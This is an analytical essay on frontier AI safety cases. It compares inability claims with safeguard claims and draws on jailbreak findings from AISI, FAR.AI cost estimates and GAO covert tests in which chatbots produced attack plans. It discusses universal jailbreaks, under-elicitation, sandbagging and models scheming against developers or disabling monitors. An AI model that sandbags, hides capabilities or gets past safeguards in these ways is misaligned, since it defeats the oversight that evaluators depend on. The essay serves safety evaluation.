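# The argument that only capability-level risk conclusions withstand adversarial users

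## Capabilities, safeguards and the two kinds of safety claim

Companies that develop large AI models usually publish their reasons for believing that a new model is safe to release. When the risk is deliberate misuse, they argue either that the model cannot do the dangerous task, or that it can but safeguards stop people from using it to do so.

Suppose a person asks two language models for a working plan to produce a chemical weapon. The weaker model answers confidently but gets several steps wrong, so the plan wouldn't work. The stronger model could give the correct steps but refuses. Neither response gives the person a usable plan. If the person spends a month rewording the request, though, they might get a working plan from the stronger model, but still not from the weaker one.

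What separates the two models is a capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, in specific conditions. The conditions matter a good deal. A model may fail a task when a tester asks plainly and pass it when the tester adds a search tool or lets it compute for longer. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, by prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. Testing that leaves the measured performance below what others could get from the same model is under-elicitation. (A model can also underperform on a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.)

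The stronger model's refusal is a safeguard, a measure that keeps people from misusing a capability the model already has. Other safeguards include filters on user inputs and model outputs, monitoring, account bans and usage policies. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can either train the model itself to decline or run a separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) and send a stock reply whenever it flags a request. The user may not be able to tell which method produced the refusal.

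An adversarial user deliberately tries to get prohibited help from a model and adapts to its defences, for example by spending a month rewording a request. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so a user who has one doesn't have to find a new one for each question.

A model's correct answers to dangerous questions may add little danger if the same answers are in any good library. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have, say, only the internet. Uplift depends on who is using the model. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the model's uplift in chemical and biological weapons to be limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to make them.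 It was less certain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

Developers also set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protection. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) defines one such threshold, the Critical level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections in response and released the model.

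OpenAI's case for releasing Astra is a safeguard-dependent conclusion, the claim that a model able to do a dangerous task is safe to release because safeguards keep users from getting it to do so. A capability-level conclusion, or inability claim, means that a model cannot do a dangerous task even with every safeguard removed. OpenAI could not have claimed this about Astra. Anthropic made this kind of argument about a different danger when it placed Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automating AI research, reasoning that the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

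Two versions of a model can have the same capabilities but different safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describes one underlying model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has added safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. Because they share an underlying model, an inability claim about biology would have to be true of both configurations or of neither.

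A safeguard is known to withstand only the attacks that people have tried on it, so adversarial users may still defeat it. A claim that a model lacks a capability has a similar weakness, because it depends on how hard the testers worked to elicit that capability.

### Safety cases and their four kinds of argument

Other industries make claims of this sort in a safety case, which is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, it spread after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt the older practice, in which a firm showed that it had followed a list of design rules. Critics thought the rules gave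 firms little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Under the newer practice, a system is presumed unsafe until the argument for its safety is persuasive. The developer typically writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their example for an AI model, the objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills at least a thousand people below one in ten million per year. The evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside testers. The scope lists the argument's assumptions and the conditions under which it holds, such as who can access the model and how long the case is valid. One example assumption is that a safeguard resists jailbreaking. A safety case that assumes this takes for granted most of what an adversarial user would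 dispute, so its readers should look at the scope before the argument.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many, whereas AI developers mostly argue at the point of release that they looked for problems and found none. The complaint applies to both conclusions above, because each relies heavily on tests of a model that already exists and could be wrong if the testers missed something.

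In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of argument that a safety case can contain, and illustrate them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond.

In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond needs no guard. By analogy, the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if its developer gave it away with all restrictions removed. In a control argument, the robber could take the diamond if others had not jailed him. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free to take the diamond but reliably leaves it alone. In a deference argument, the head of the security service vouches that the diamond is secure, and the owner takes her word for it. Her counterpart is an AI adviser, at least as credible as human decision-makers, that assures people another system is safe. Clymer and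 colleagues thought in 2024 that AI systems fell far short of the credibility this would need.

Filters and monitoring belong under control. Refusals trained into the model belong under trustworthiness, where Clymer and colleagues list robustness to jailbreaks and obedience to the developer's rules among the behaviours a developer might try to establish. When a separate classifier triggers the refusal, it is a filter and counts as control, even though the user sees the same message. Usage policies fit less neatly, since they enter as assumptions about the setting, for example that companies with permission to train the model further will follow the terms of service. That assumption fails for adversarial users, who by definition do not follow the terms, though it may be fair for most customers.

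A safeguard-dependent conclusion therefore usually combines control and trustworthiness arguments, both of which require the developer to keep the model's weights secure. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the filters. An inability argument does not depend on secure weights, because its conclusion is that the model would be harmless in anyone's hands. Testers support that conclusion with proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen so that a model that fails them would also be unable to do the dangerous task.

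Arguments from safeguards can take hostile users into account. A control argument, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, assumes that some users will pursue the best strategy open to them, and a red team (testers who play the attacker) then tries to show that these strategies fail. The reasoning is the same as in an inability argument, but it covers the model and its restrictions together. Arguments from trustworthiness are more vulnerable to hostile users. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluators may spend less effort looking for jailbreaks than users collectively spend after release, so the good behaviour seen in testing may not last.

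They also expected developers to move from inability arguments towards the others as models improved, since a model that can do most useful work will probably be able to do some dangerous work too. Buhl and colleagues made the same prediction, and Astra's release above a Critical threshold is consistent with it.

### Testing a model with its refusals removed

A tester who has only the finished products cannot easily tell the two models in the opening example apart, because the stronger one refuses the question and a refusal does not show whether it could have answered correctly. Developers therefore test a version that does not refuse, called a helpful-only or pre-mitigation model. Bowen and colleagues define it as a model with no safety measures applied, which refuses no request and is at least about as capable as the finished model on harmless subjects.

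Ordinary training does not always produce a helpful-only model. A company that trains for usefulness and refusal at the same time has to build one specially for the test. Companies have varied in how thoroughly they do this. Bowen and colleagues found that models which Meta described as tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests, and that Anthropic had reported results from a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused. Each leftover refusal looks like a failure to perform, which makes the model seem less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

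Once the refusals are fully removed, the test estimates what an adversary could do with unrestricted access to the model. Bowen and colleagues name several routes to such access. An adversary could jailbreak the model or use a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a company's model further on their own data and can be used to train the refusals away. Thieves or insiders could also take the weights. If the helpful-only model cannot do the dangerous task under serious elicitation, an adversary would gain little from any of these routes. A test of the finished product cannot support that inference, however many requests the product refuses. It can show how the safeguards performed against the attacks the testers tried, which a test of the helpful-only model cannot do because that model has no safeguards.

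A test of the finished model gives only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do, because jailbreaking methods keep changing. Bowen and colleagues say much the same about the helpful-only test, because testers cannot always bring out everything a model can do.

In a survey of the companies' reports in early 2025, few covered both the safeguarded model and a low-refusal version. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 dealt only with the safeguarded model, Anthropic's testing concentrated on the low-refusal version, and OpenAI's report on o1 was the exception that compared the two. More recent reports sometimes cover both. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) compares the model's cyber skills with its predecessor's "when operating without safeguards". In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that the helpful-only version remained well below the ability required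 to run a political or commercial influence campaign without human help, and that the fully trained version refused. Only the first of those findings would still matter to someone who had a jailbreak.

Bowen and colleagues combine the two tests and attach advice to each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Finished model refuses dangerous requests | Finished model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful-only model shows no dangerous capability** | Probably safe, even with weights anyone can download | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable successor arrives |
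| **Helpful-only model shows dangerous capability** | May be safe behind access that the company controls, if it protects the weights and keeps testing the safeguards | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

They tested the scheme on four models that were current in 2024. The companies had not given them helpful-only versions, so to keep refusals from affecting the capability results they used WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions related to dangerous chemistry knowledge but mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To measure refusal, they had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with between 10 and 15 per cent of these, or four to six requests, and GPT-4o complied with half. On the multiple-choice questions, o1 and GPT-4o scored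 70 to 75 per cent, Claude about 55 and Gemini about 45.

Bowen and colleagues then asked what score should count as dangerous. With a threshold of 60 per cent, Claude and Gemini are safe because they lack the knowledge, and o1 is safe only as long as its refusals hold. With a threshold of 80 per cent, all four models are safe because they lack the knowledge, and GPT-4o's readiness to answer becomes a problem for its successors. Bowen and colleagues do not present these results as real safety assessments, and the evidence would be too thin for that, since 39 requests and a chemistry quiz stood in for weapons work. The exercise does show that an inability claim depends heavily on who sets the threshold, because the same scores can support the claim at one threshold and rule it out at another.

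## The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a developer has settled what score on a dangerous task counts as too high. The argument for trusting inability claims over safeguards then has four premises:

1. A release decision must hold against whatever any user tries.
2. No input can unlock a capability that the model lacks.
3. Tests support a safeguard claim only up to the effort that testers spent attacking the safeguards.
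4. The effort of real attackers is unknown, they adapt to the defences, and they may try harder than the testers did.

People can draw the strong conclusion from these premises that only inability claims withstand adversarial users, or the comparative conclusion that inability claims withstand them better than safeguard claims do.

The reason for premise 1 is that a company selling access to the public can't pick its customers by their intentions, and one success may be enough if the harm is a mass-casualty weapon. Taken literally, though, the premise would forbid a release whenever a single very patient person could get through the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) instead requires expected harm to stay below a set level. Its users of concern are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would have to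 work for more than two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm.

In the scheme proposed by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, a paid red team tries to get the protected model to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes. The developer then uses those times in a calculation that treats safeguards as slowing people down without necessarily stopping them. As an invented example, suppose someone needs 100 answers and can use ten a day, so they would need ten days with the unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards for all 100 requests takes another 60 days, then after 70 days they have the same chance of success as a user of the unprotected model has after ten. If hardly anyone is willing to spend 70 days, the expected harm is low even though the safeguards can fail. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call this a toy model with highly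 uncertain parameters, and they concede that the approach is hard to justify where a few answers would be enough to do significant harm. Still, one successful jailbreak doesn't refute a safeguard claim made in this way.

Premise 2 is close to a definition, since an inability claim has to hold "even absent any safeguards" (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI*). *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends this to a model that is motivated to do the dangerous thing and faces no other obstacle. A jailbreak cannot release a capability that is absent in this sense. But testers can observe only failures, and under-elicitation produces failures too. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how testers elicited them is really a claim about a testing configuration.

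The last two premises concern effort. Clymer and colleagues (2024) call a model a "pushover" if it behaves well until people put large resources into jailbreaking it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues explain why those resources grow after release. Far more people gain access, and many who mean no harm look for jailbreaks and share them, so novices can use methods they could never have found themselves.

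*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the inference that premise 4 is meant to rebut. The naive argument is that if the developer's own people cannot cause harm with the protected model, then outsiders cannot either. In the researchers' view, this argument needs supplementing, because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's people did. They propose giving the red team compensating advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a version of the model with the defences loosened. This weakens premise 4 without removing it, since the developer still has to judge how much extra effort the advantages make up for.

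Even if all four premises are true, the strong conclusion doesn't follow. They show that safeguard claims depend on the testers' effort, but they don't establish whether inability claims do too. To justify the word "only", the argument needs a fifth premise, that inability claims don't depend on that effort. The comparative conclusion needs a weaker premise, that inability claims depend less on the testers' effort or fail less badly when that effort falls short.

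### The two claims as inequalities

Write *M* for the model with every safeguard removed, *P* for the protected product and *D* for the danger level. Let score(*M*, *e*) be the bare model's performance on the dangerous task under elicitation method *e*, and let best(*M*) be the highest score that any method would get from it. In the same way, score(*P*, *a*) is the performance that attack *a* gets from the protected product, and best(*P*) is the highest score over all attacks. The two claims are then:

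Inability: best(*M*) < *D*

Safeguard: best(*P*) < *D*

Inability entails the safeguard claim on two conditions. Safeguards must only subtract, meaning that an attack never gets more out of the product than the same input would get out of the bare model. Testers must also be able to do whatever attackers can, so that every attack is among the elicitation methods that best(*M*) covers. Then for any attack *a*:

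score(*P*, *a*) ≤ score(*M*, *a*) ≤ best(*M*) < *D*

The inability claim entails the safeguard claim, but not vice versa. For example, a model could score 80 per cent without its safeguards but never more than 5 per cent with them, whatever the attack. If the danger level is 60 per cent, that model meets the safeguard claim but fails the inability claim.

This structure explains a remark by Shah and colleagues that a capability test is a special case of testing the defences, in which no defences are in place. Clymer and colleagues make the same connection when they reuse the steps of an inability argument in an argument for control.

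Both conditions can fail in practice. A finished product may come with search, memory and other software that the bare test version lacked, so *P* can do things testers never saw *M* do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case for an AI system that might act covertly against its developer. It lists this problem among the open objections to the inability part and rates it high. The obvious fix is to give the bare model the same software during the test.

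It is harder to guarantee that testers can do whatever attackers can. Goemans and colleagues propose matching the elicitation effort to the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but for the most capable ones, testers would use the best known methods until further work brings diminishing returns. The researchers admit that this may still fall short against a state, which could use a private database of software vulnerabilities to train the model better than the testers did. They would therefore set the danger level conservatively, so that the model could improve somewhat after release without becoming dangerous.

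The entailment is also a problem for the view that inability claims are better supported. A claim can never be more probable than something it entails, so as long as the two conditions hold, inability is at most as likely as the safeguard claim for any one model, on any evidence. The safeguard claim is true if the model is unable, because there is then nothing for its safeguards to prevent, and it may still be true if the model is able.

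The comparison therefore has to be between different models. One developer has a weak model and argues that it can't do the task. Another has a strong model, has already seen it do the task without safeguards, and must rely entirely on safeguards. The comparative conclusion is that the first developer is usually in the safer position, which is compatible with the logic above.

### What a finite test can support

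Both inequalities cover every possible attempt, but testers can make only some of them. If they try a hundred elicitation methods, their highest score is a lower bound on best(*M*), and they can't tell from the test how much higher the true value is, if at all. Attacks on the protected product also give only a lower bound on best(*P*). Both claims need an upper bound, so in each case the developer must add an assumption about how much more a determined outsider could achieve.

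The fifth premise is therefore false, and the strong conclusion fails with it. Clymer and colleagues state the missing assumption in their inability argument, whose last step is that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users at finding dangerous strategies. They expect this to be hard to justify because users will combine the model with other software in ways the red team did not think of. The control argument needs the same step. Clymer and colleagues give both arguments their top rating for maximum strength, meaning how convincing each could be.

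Some outside reviewers trust inability arguments much less. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes from experience in safety-critical industries that behavioural tests of a black-box model, one whose workings the tester can't inspect, are not enough on their own for a high-stakes release. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, reviewers of a revised case that relies heavily on control measures find that many objections that would defeat an inability argument alone matter less there. They see strong reasons to drop the inability argument altogether. Both documents concern models that might scheme against their developers and could have reasons to hide what they can do, so the conclusions do not fully apply to misuse by people. But one of the reviewers' objections, that several tests which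 look independent share the same method, applies to any inability claim.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) presents a more theoretical version of this worry. It starts from the fact that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws, and others, can answer as if it drew fewer. An evaluator who sees only the replies can show that the model draws a distinction, but can't show that it doesn't without assuming that the model is cooperating. Developers do assume this in ordinary misuse testing, and whether they should is a question about sandbagging.

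The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on the test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the probability of a clean result if the risk were high with its probability if the risk were acceptable. For example, suppose a test uses 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public set AdvBench, and the rate of harmful answers is either a given figure or half of it. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result cuts the odds on the higher rate about fourteenfold. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it cuts the odds by less than a quarter. Once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answers cannot halve the odds.

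Testing a model on a fixed list of prompts therefore gives poor evidence about rare failures, which are what adversarial users look for. Kaur finds that a clean result on such a test is almost no evidence about whether the model could produce a given harmful output under some elicitation, while one reproducible success in eliciting that output is strong evidence that it could.

Skilled attempts provide much stronger evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign would succeed nine times in ten against a risky model and one time in ten against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable, as much as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. The developer learns nothing from a failed campaign if it was equally likely to succeed against both kinds of model, however high its success rate.

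If a model lacks a capability, every attempt to elicit it fails, and if a set of safeguards has no hole, every attack fails. A failed attempt is therefore stronger evidence for either claim the more likely it would have been to succeed if the capability or the hole had existed.

Inability testers have an advantage here because they work directly on the weights, face no refusals, and can train the model further on worked examples of the task. A customer using the model through the company's website can do none of this, so the testers may well get better performance from the model than he can. Clymer and colleagues regard failure after such training as strong evidence that the model can't do the task, at least by the strategies in the examples. But they list several ways the training might miss a capability, such as using examples that are too few or too similar.

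A red team that attacks safeguards has advantages too. It may know how the defences work, it can revise its attacks more easily than an outsider, and it can use AI systems to help. But it must still find an attack that works, and after release thousands of other people will be searching for one. Someone testing whether the model lacks a skill can instead modify the model to bring that skill out.

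Careful testers have this advantage when a model's weights stay private. If anyone can download the weights, attackers can also train the model, and they have years to do it. Careless testers may not have the advantage. *Frontier Lag* cites a finding by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, that models which fail when tested without tools often succeed once testers elicit their abilities better.

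### Gradual and sudden failure

The better argument for the comparative conclusion is about what happens when testers have missed something. An example with invented scores uses two models and a danger level of 60 per cent. Model A's developer relies on the model's inability, and model B's developer relies on safeguards.

| | Best score in testing | Best score after a later discovery | Distance from the danger level afterwards |
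|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A, without safeguards** | 20% | 35%, through better elicitation | 25 points below |
| **Model B, with safeguards** | 5% | 80%, through one universal jailbreak | 20 points above |

Model B looked safer on the test results alone, because it scored 55 points below the danger level and model A scored only 40 below. The later discovery was bad for both developers, but only one of the two claims turned out to be false.

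The difference arises because model B could score 80 per cent all along. A universal jailbreak, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues use the term, gets the same answers as unrestricted access would, so it restores the whole capability at once. In the earlier calculation, it would cut the 60 days of evasion to almost nothing for everyone who obtained it, though only one person had to find it. If the first test of model A was a good one, better elicitation would not uncover a hidden capability of that size.

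That last condition matters because elicitation gains can also be steep. Suppose that model A's task has ten steps, which succeed or fail independently and must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 85 per cent of the time finishes the task about 20 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent a step it finishes 35 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it finishes 60 per cent of the time and reaches the danger level. The first five-point improvement adds 15 points to the final score, and the second adds 25. A developer who saw only the first gain would overestimate the safety margin.

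Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin by testing the model on easier versions of the task and on its component parts. If the model fails even these, a modest gain from better tools is unlikely to make it dangerous. If it passes nearly all of them, as in the ten-step example, such a gain could be enough, a risk the final score doesn't show.

They think that control arguments can also have a wide margin, but their example is a model that is far from being able to copy its own weights out of the company. In that example the model is the adversary, and the margin comes from its limited ability. When the adversary is a person and the model is already capable, the margin has to come from how long the safeguards delay that person. Someone else can remove that delay by discovering a way around the safeguards, even if neither the person nor the model changes.

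Clymer and colleagues draw a related distinction between independent and correlated failures after release. If failures are independent, a developer that widens access in stages can see them become more frequent and intervene. Correlated failures may give no such warning. For instance, a single jailbreak might make a model misbehave and also disable the other models meant to monitor it, in which case several layers of safeguards give less protection than their number suggests.

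However, a sudden loss of safeguards does not necessarily cause a sudden rise in harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak appears and the model starts to behave as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because misuse attempts take time. They assume the developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which is soon enough in this simulation but would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

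The premises leave out one point in favour of safeguards, which is that developers may have a chance to repair a failure. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it when a jailbreak appears or when a claim of inability proves wrong. But developers also need inability claims when they release weights for anyone to download, and Goemans and colleagues point out that such a model can't effectively be taken offline, since people can copy it and pass it on. An error about model A may therefore be smaller than one about model B but last much longer.

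### Reporting both kinds of result

If enough effort could overturn either claim, readers of a safety report would want to know how much of the apparent safety depends on each. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies publish test results from before and after they apply safeguards, for every major model. In the notation above, these are the best scores that testers found for *M* and for *P*. For model B they would be 80 and 5 per cent, and the public would be relying on the safeguards for the 75-point difference. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that a company that published only the second figure would leave outsiders unable to judge how much risk would follow if the safeguards failed.

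Bowen and colleagues argue that tests should inform development plans as well as release decisions, so their scheme of four outcomes gives advice about a model's successors even when the model itself is harmless. They are replying to the objection that a safety case needs only one sound argument, and that measuring how often a model refuses to try a dangerous task therefore seems wasteful once a developer has shown that the model can't do it.

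They advise readers to leave a margin because capability results are only lower bounds. The third part of their proposal is that companies should test how hard the safeguards are to get round, as well as counting refusals of plainly worded requests.

Full results could help an attacker, so Bowen and colleagues would let companies publish only whether a model crossed each threshold and give the details in confidence to a government institute. They also want these institutes to have access to the helpful-only model, so that someone other than the developer can repeat the capability tests. When they wrote, in early 2025, the second draft of the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act called for companies to compare risk with and without safeguards. California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed, did not explicitly call for both assessments.

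The proposal creates a security problem, because a company that builds a helpful-only model specially for the test then has to keep people from stealing it. Bowen and colleagues think strict limits on access can deal with this.

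## How far tests of refusals and filters can be trusted

Whether safeguard claims depend on how hard people attack the safeguards is partly an empirical question. In most published tests, the attackers succeeded within hours, and sometimes within minutes. If professional attackers regularly spent months on a well-defended model and failed, few people would worry about what an outsider could do with one more month.

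### Effort and cost in published tests

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in partnership with the companies that make them. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken systems gave prohibited answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

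AISI's experts also tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They got past the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The later system took them more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and they had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one. It cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answers were accurate or that a novice could have used them.

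Seven hours is a real improvement, but it applies to one of the subjects companies defend most heavily. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says a jailbreak takes five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights, whose refusals and filters outsiders can remove, were about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones.

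AISI found almost no sign that more capable models resist attack better. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Resistance seems to depend on how much a company has invested in its defences, and on which subjects. Saying that a model's safeguards take seven hours to break therefore means little without specifying the subject and the kind of access.

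Later results from the institute are in the same range. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. In May, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, reported that Davies's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Automation also makes the reported times harder to interpret, because an expert may spend weeks building a tool and then need very little time for each model it works on.

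A dollar price for finding a jailbreak is easier to compare with what an attacker can afford. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, published price estimates for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Each estimate is what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against the models under identical conditions.

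| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | SpaceXAI | $58 across every subject tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | Google | Under $300 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Anthropic | None found; above $14,000 if one exists |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | OpenAI | None found; above $14,000 if one exists |

The search stopped finding anything at $14,000, so the true price could be much higher. The people safeguards are supposed to stop could also easily afford it, since the novices in the safeguards case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues have up to $30,000, about twice $14,000.

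FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort. When it added real expertise, it found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. It also left some known attacks out of the test. But its prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which an outsider would have to build or replace.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests, may since have failed, or may already have failed when the results came out. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he knew the leaderboard result when the essay appeared five days later. The essay doesn't specify how much effort the jailbreak took or whether it was found after FAR.AI's tests, so it can't show how long the clean result lasted. It does support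 FAR.AI's warning that finding no jailbreak in one set of attacks doesn't certify a model as secure.

FAR.AI argues that attackers refused by one model will try others, so overall security depends on the weakest models within reach. If a weakly defended model is just as capable as a better-defended one, good safeguards on the latter prevent little harm. A new jailbreak of the better-defended model would also add little uplift, since the attacker could already get the same help elsewhere for $58.

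### Covert tests by the US government

The companies knew about most of AISI's tests. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid, according to the news site MeriTalk.

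GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that all four platforms produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, but the investigators got past them with methods that GAO calls common. None of the information was new, but the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that they were feasible.

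IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the plans had inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and set an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience, so OpenAI asked which details had come from ChatGPT. GAO replied that ChatGPT had in the end supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

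The most serious objection came from Anthropic. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports its argument that GAO couldn't measure uplift because it had no comparison group working without an AI model. GAO also couldn't rank the platforms, because they hadn't all faced the same scenario. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed that its tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons between platforms. It also accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

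Without the missing comparison, it's unclear how much the plans would have helped a real attacker, but the test still found that the safeguards failed to stop people from getting what the companies meant to withhold. SpaceXAI's defence is weaker. The company told GAO that it adjusts its moderation to the customer, and that the paid US accounts in the test count as lower risk than free or foreign ones. But an attacker can also buy a paid account, and would then face the same lighter moderation.

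All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI also took the requests behind 325 of the responses and reran them on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK. Nobody outside the company has verified that result. Even if it is right, it shows only that Astra handles those old requests better. The investigators wrote them for an older model and changed their approach as they went, so finding out whether they would fail against Astra would require letting them try again.

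The tests also illustrate why counting refusals can mislead. In discussions with GAO about more than 300 of its prompts, one company classed about a third of the results as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something safer, according to a GAO official cited by FedScoop. By that count the safeguards worked nearly every time, but the investigators still got a plan. However, GAO's scenarios involved bombs and power lines, and AISI found that companies defend some subjects much more strongly than others, so the results are little evidence of how the same products would have handled a determined request for help with a biological weapon.

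### What a test without a failure can prove

Companies often support a safeguard claim with a large number of harmful prompts that the model refused. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from a large collection and gets no harmful answer. The true rate of harmful answers, *p*, may still be above zero. If the prompts are independent, the probability of a run with no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the rate at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

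(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 in 10,000

For any large number of prompts *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a million attempts of the same kind would produce about 300 harmful answers. The test gives no reason to expect that many, but it can't rule them out at the usual confidence level. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, Kaur calculates a bound of one in 174.

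A million attempts is a realistic number. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, an average of about one for every 29 attempts.

The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent, but many come from the same templates and tend to fail or succeed together. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 1,000. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

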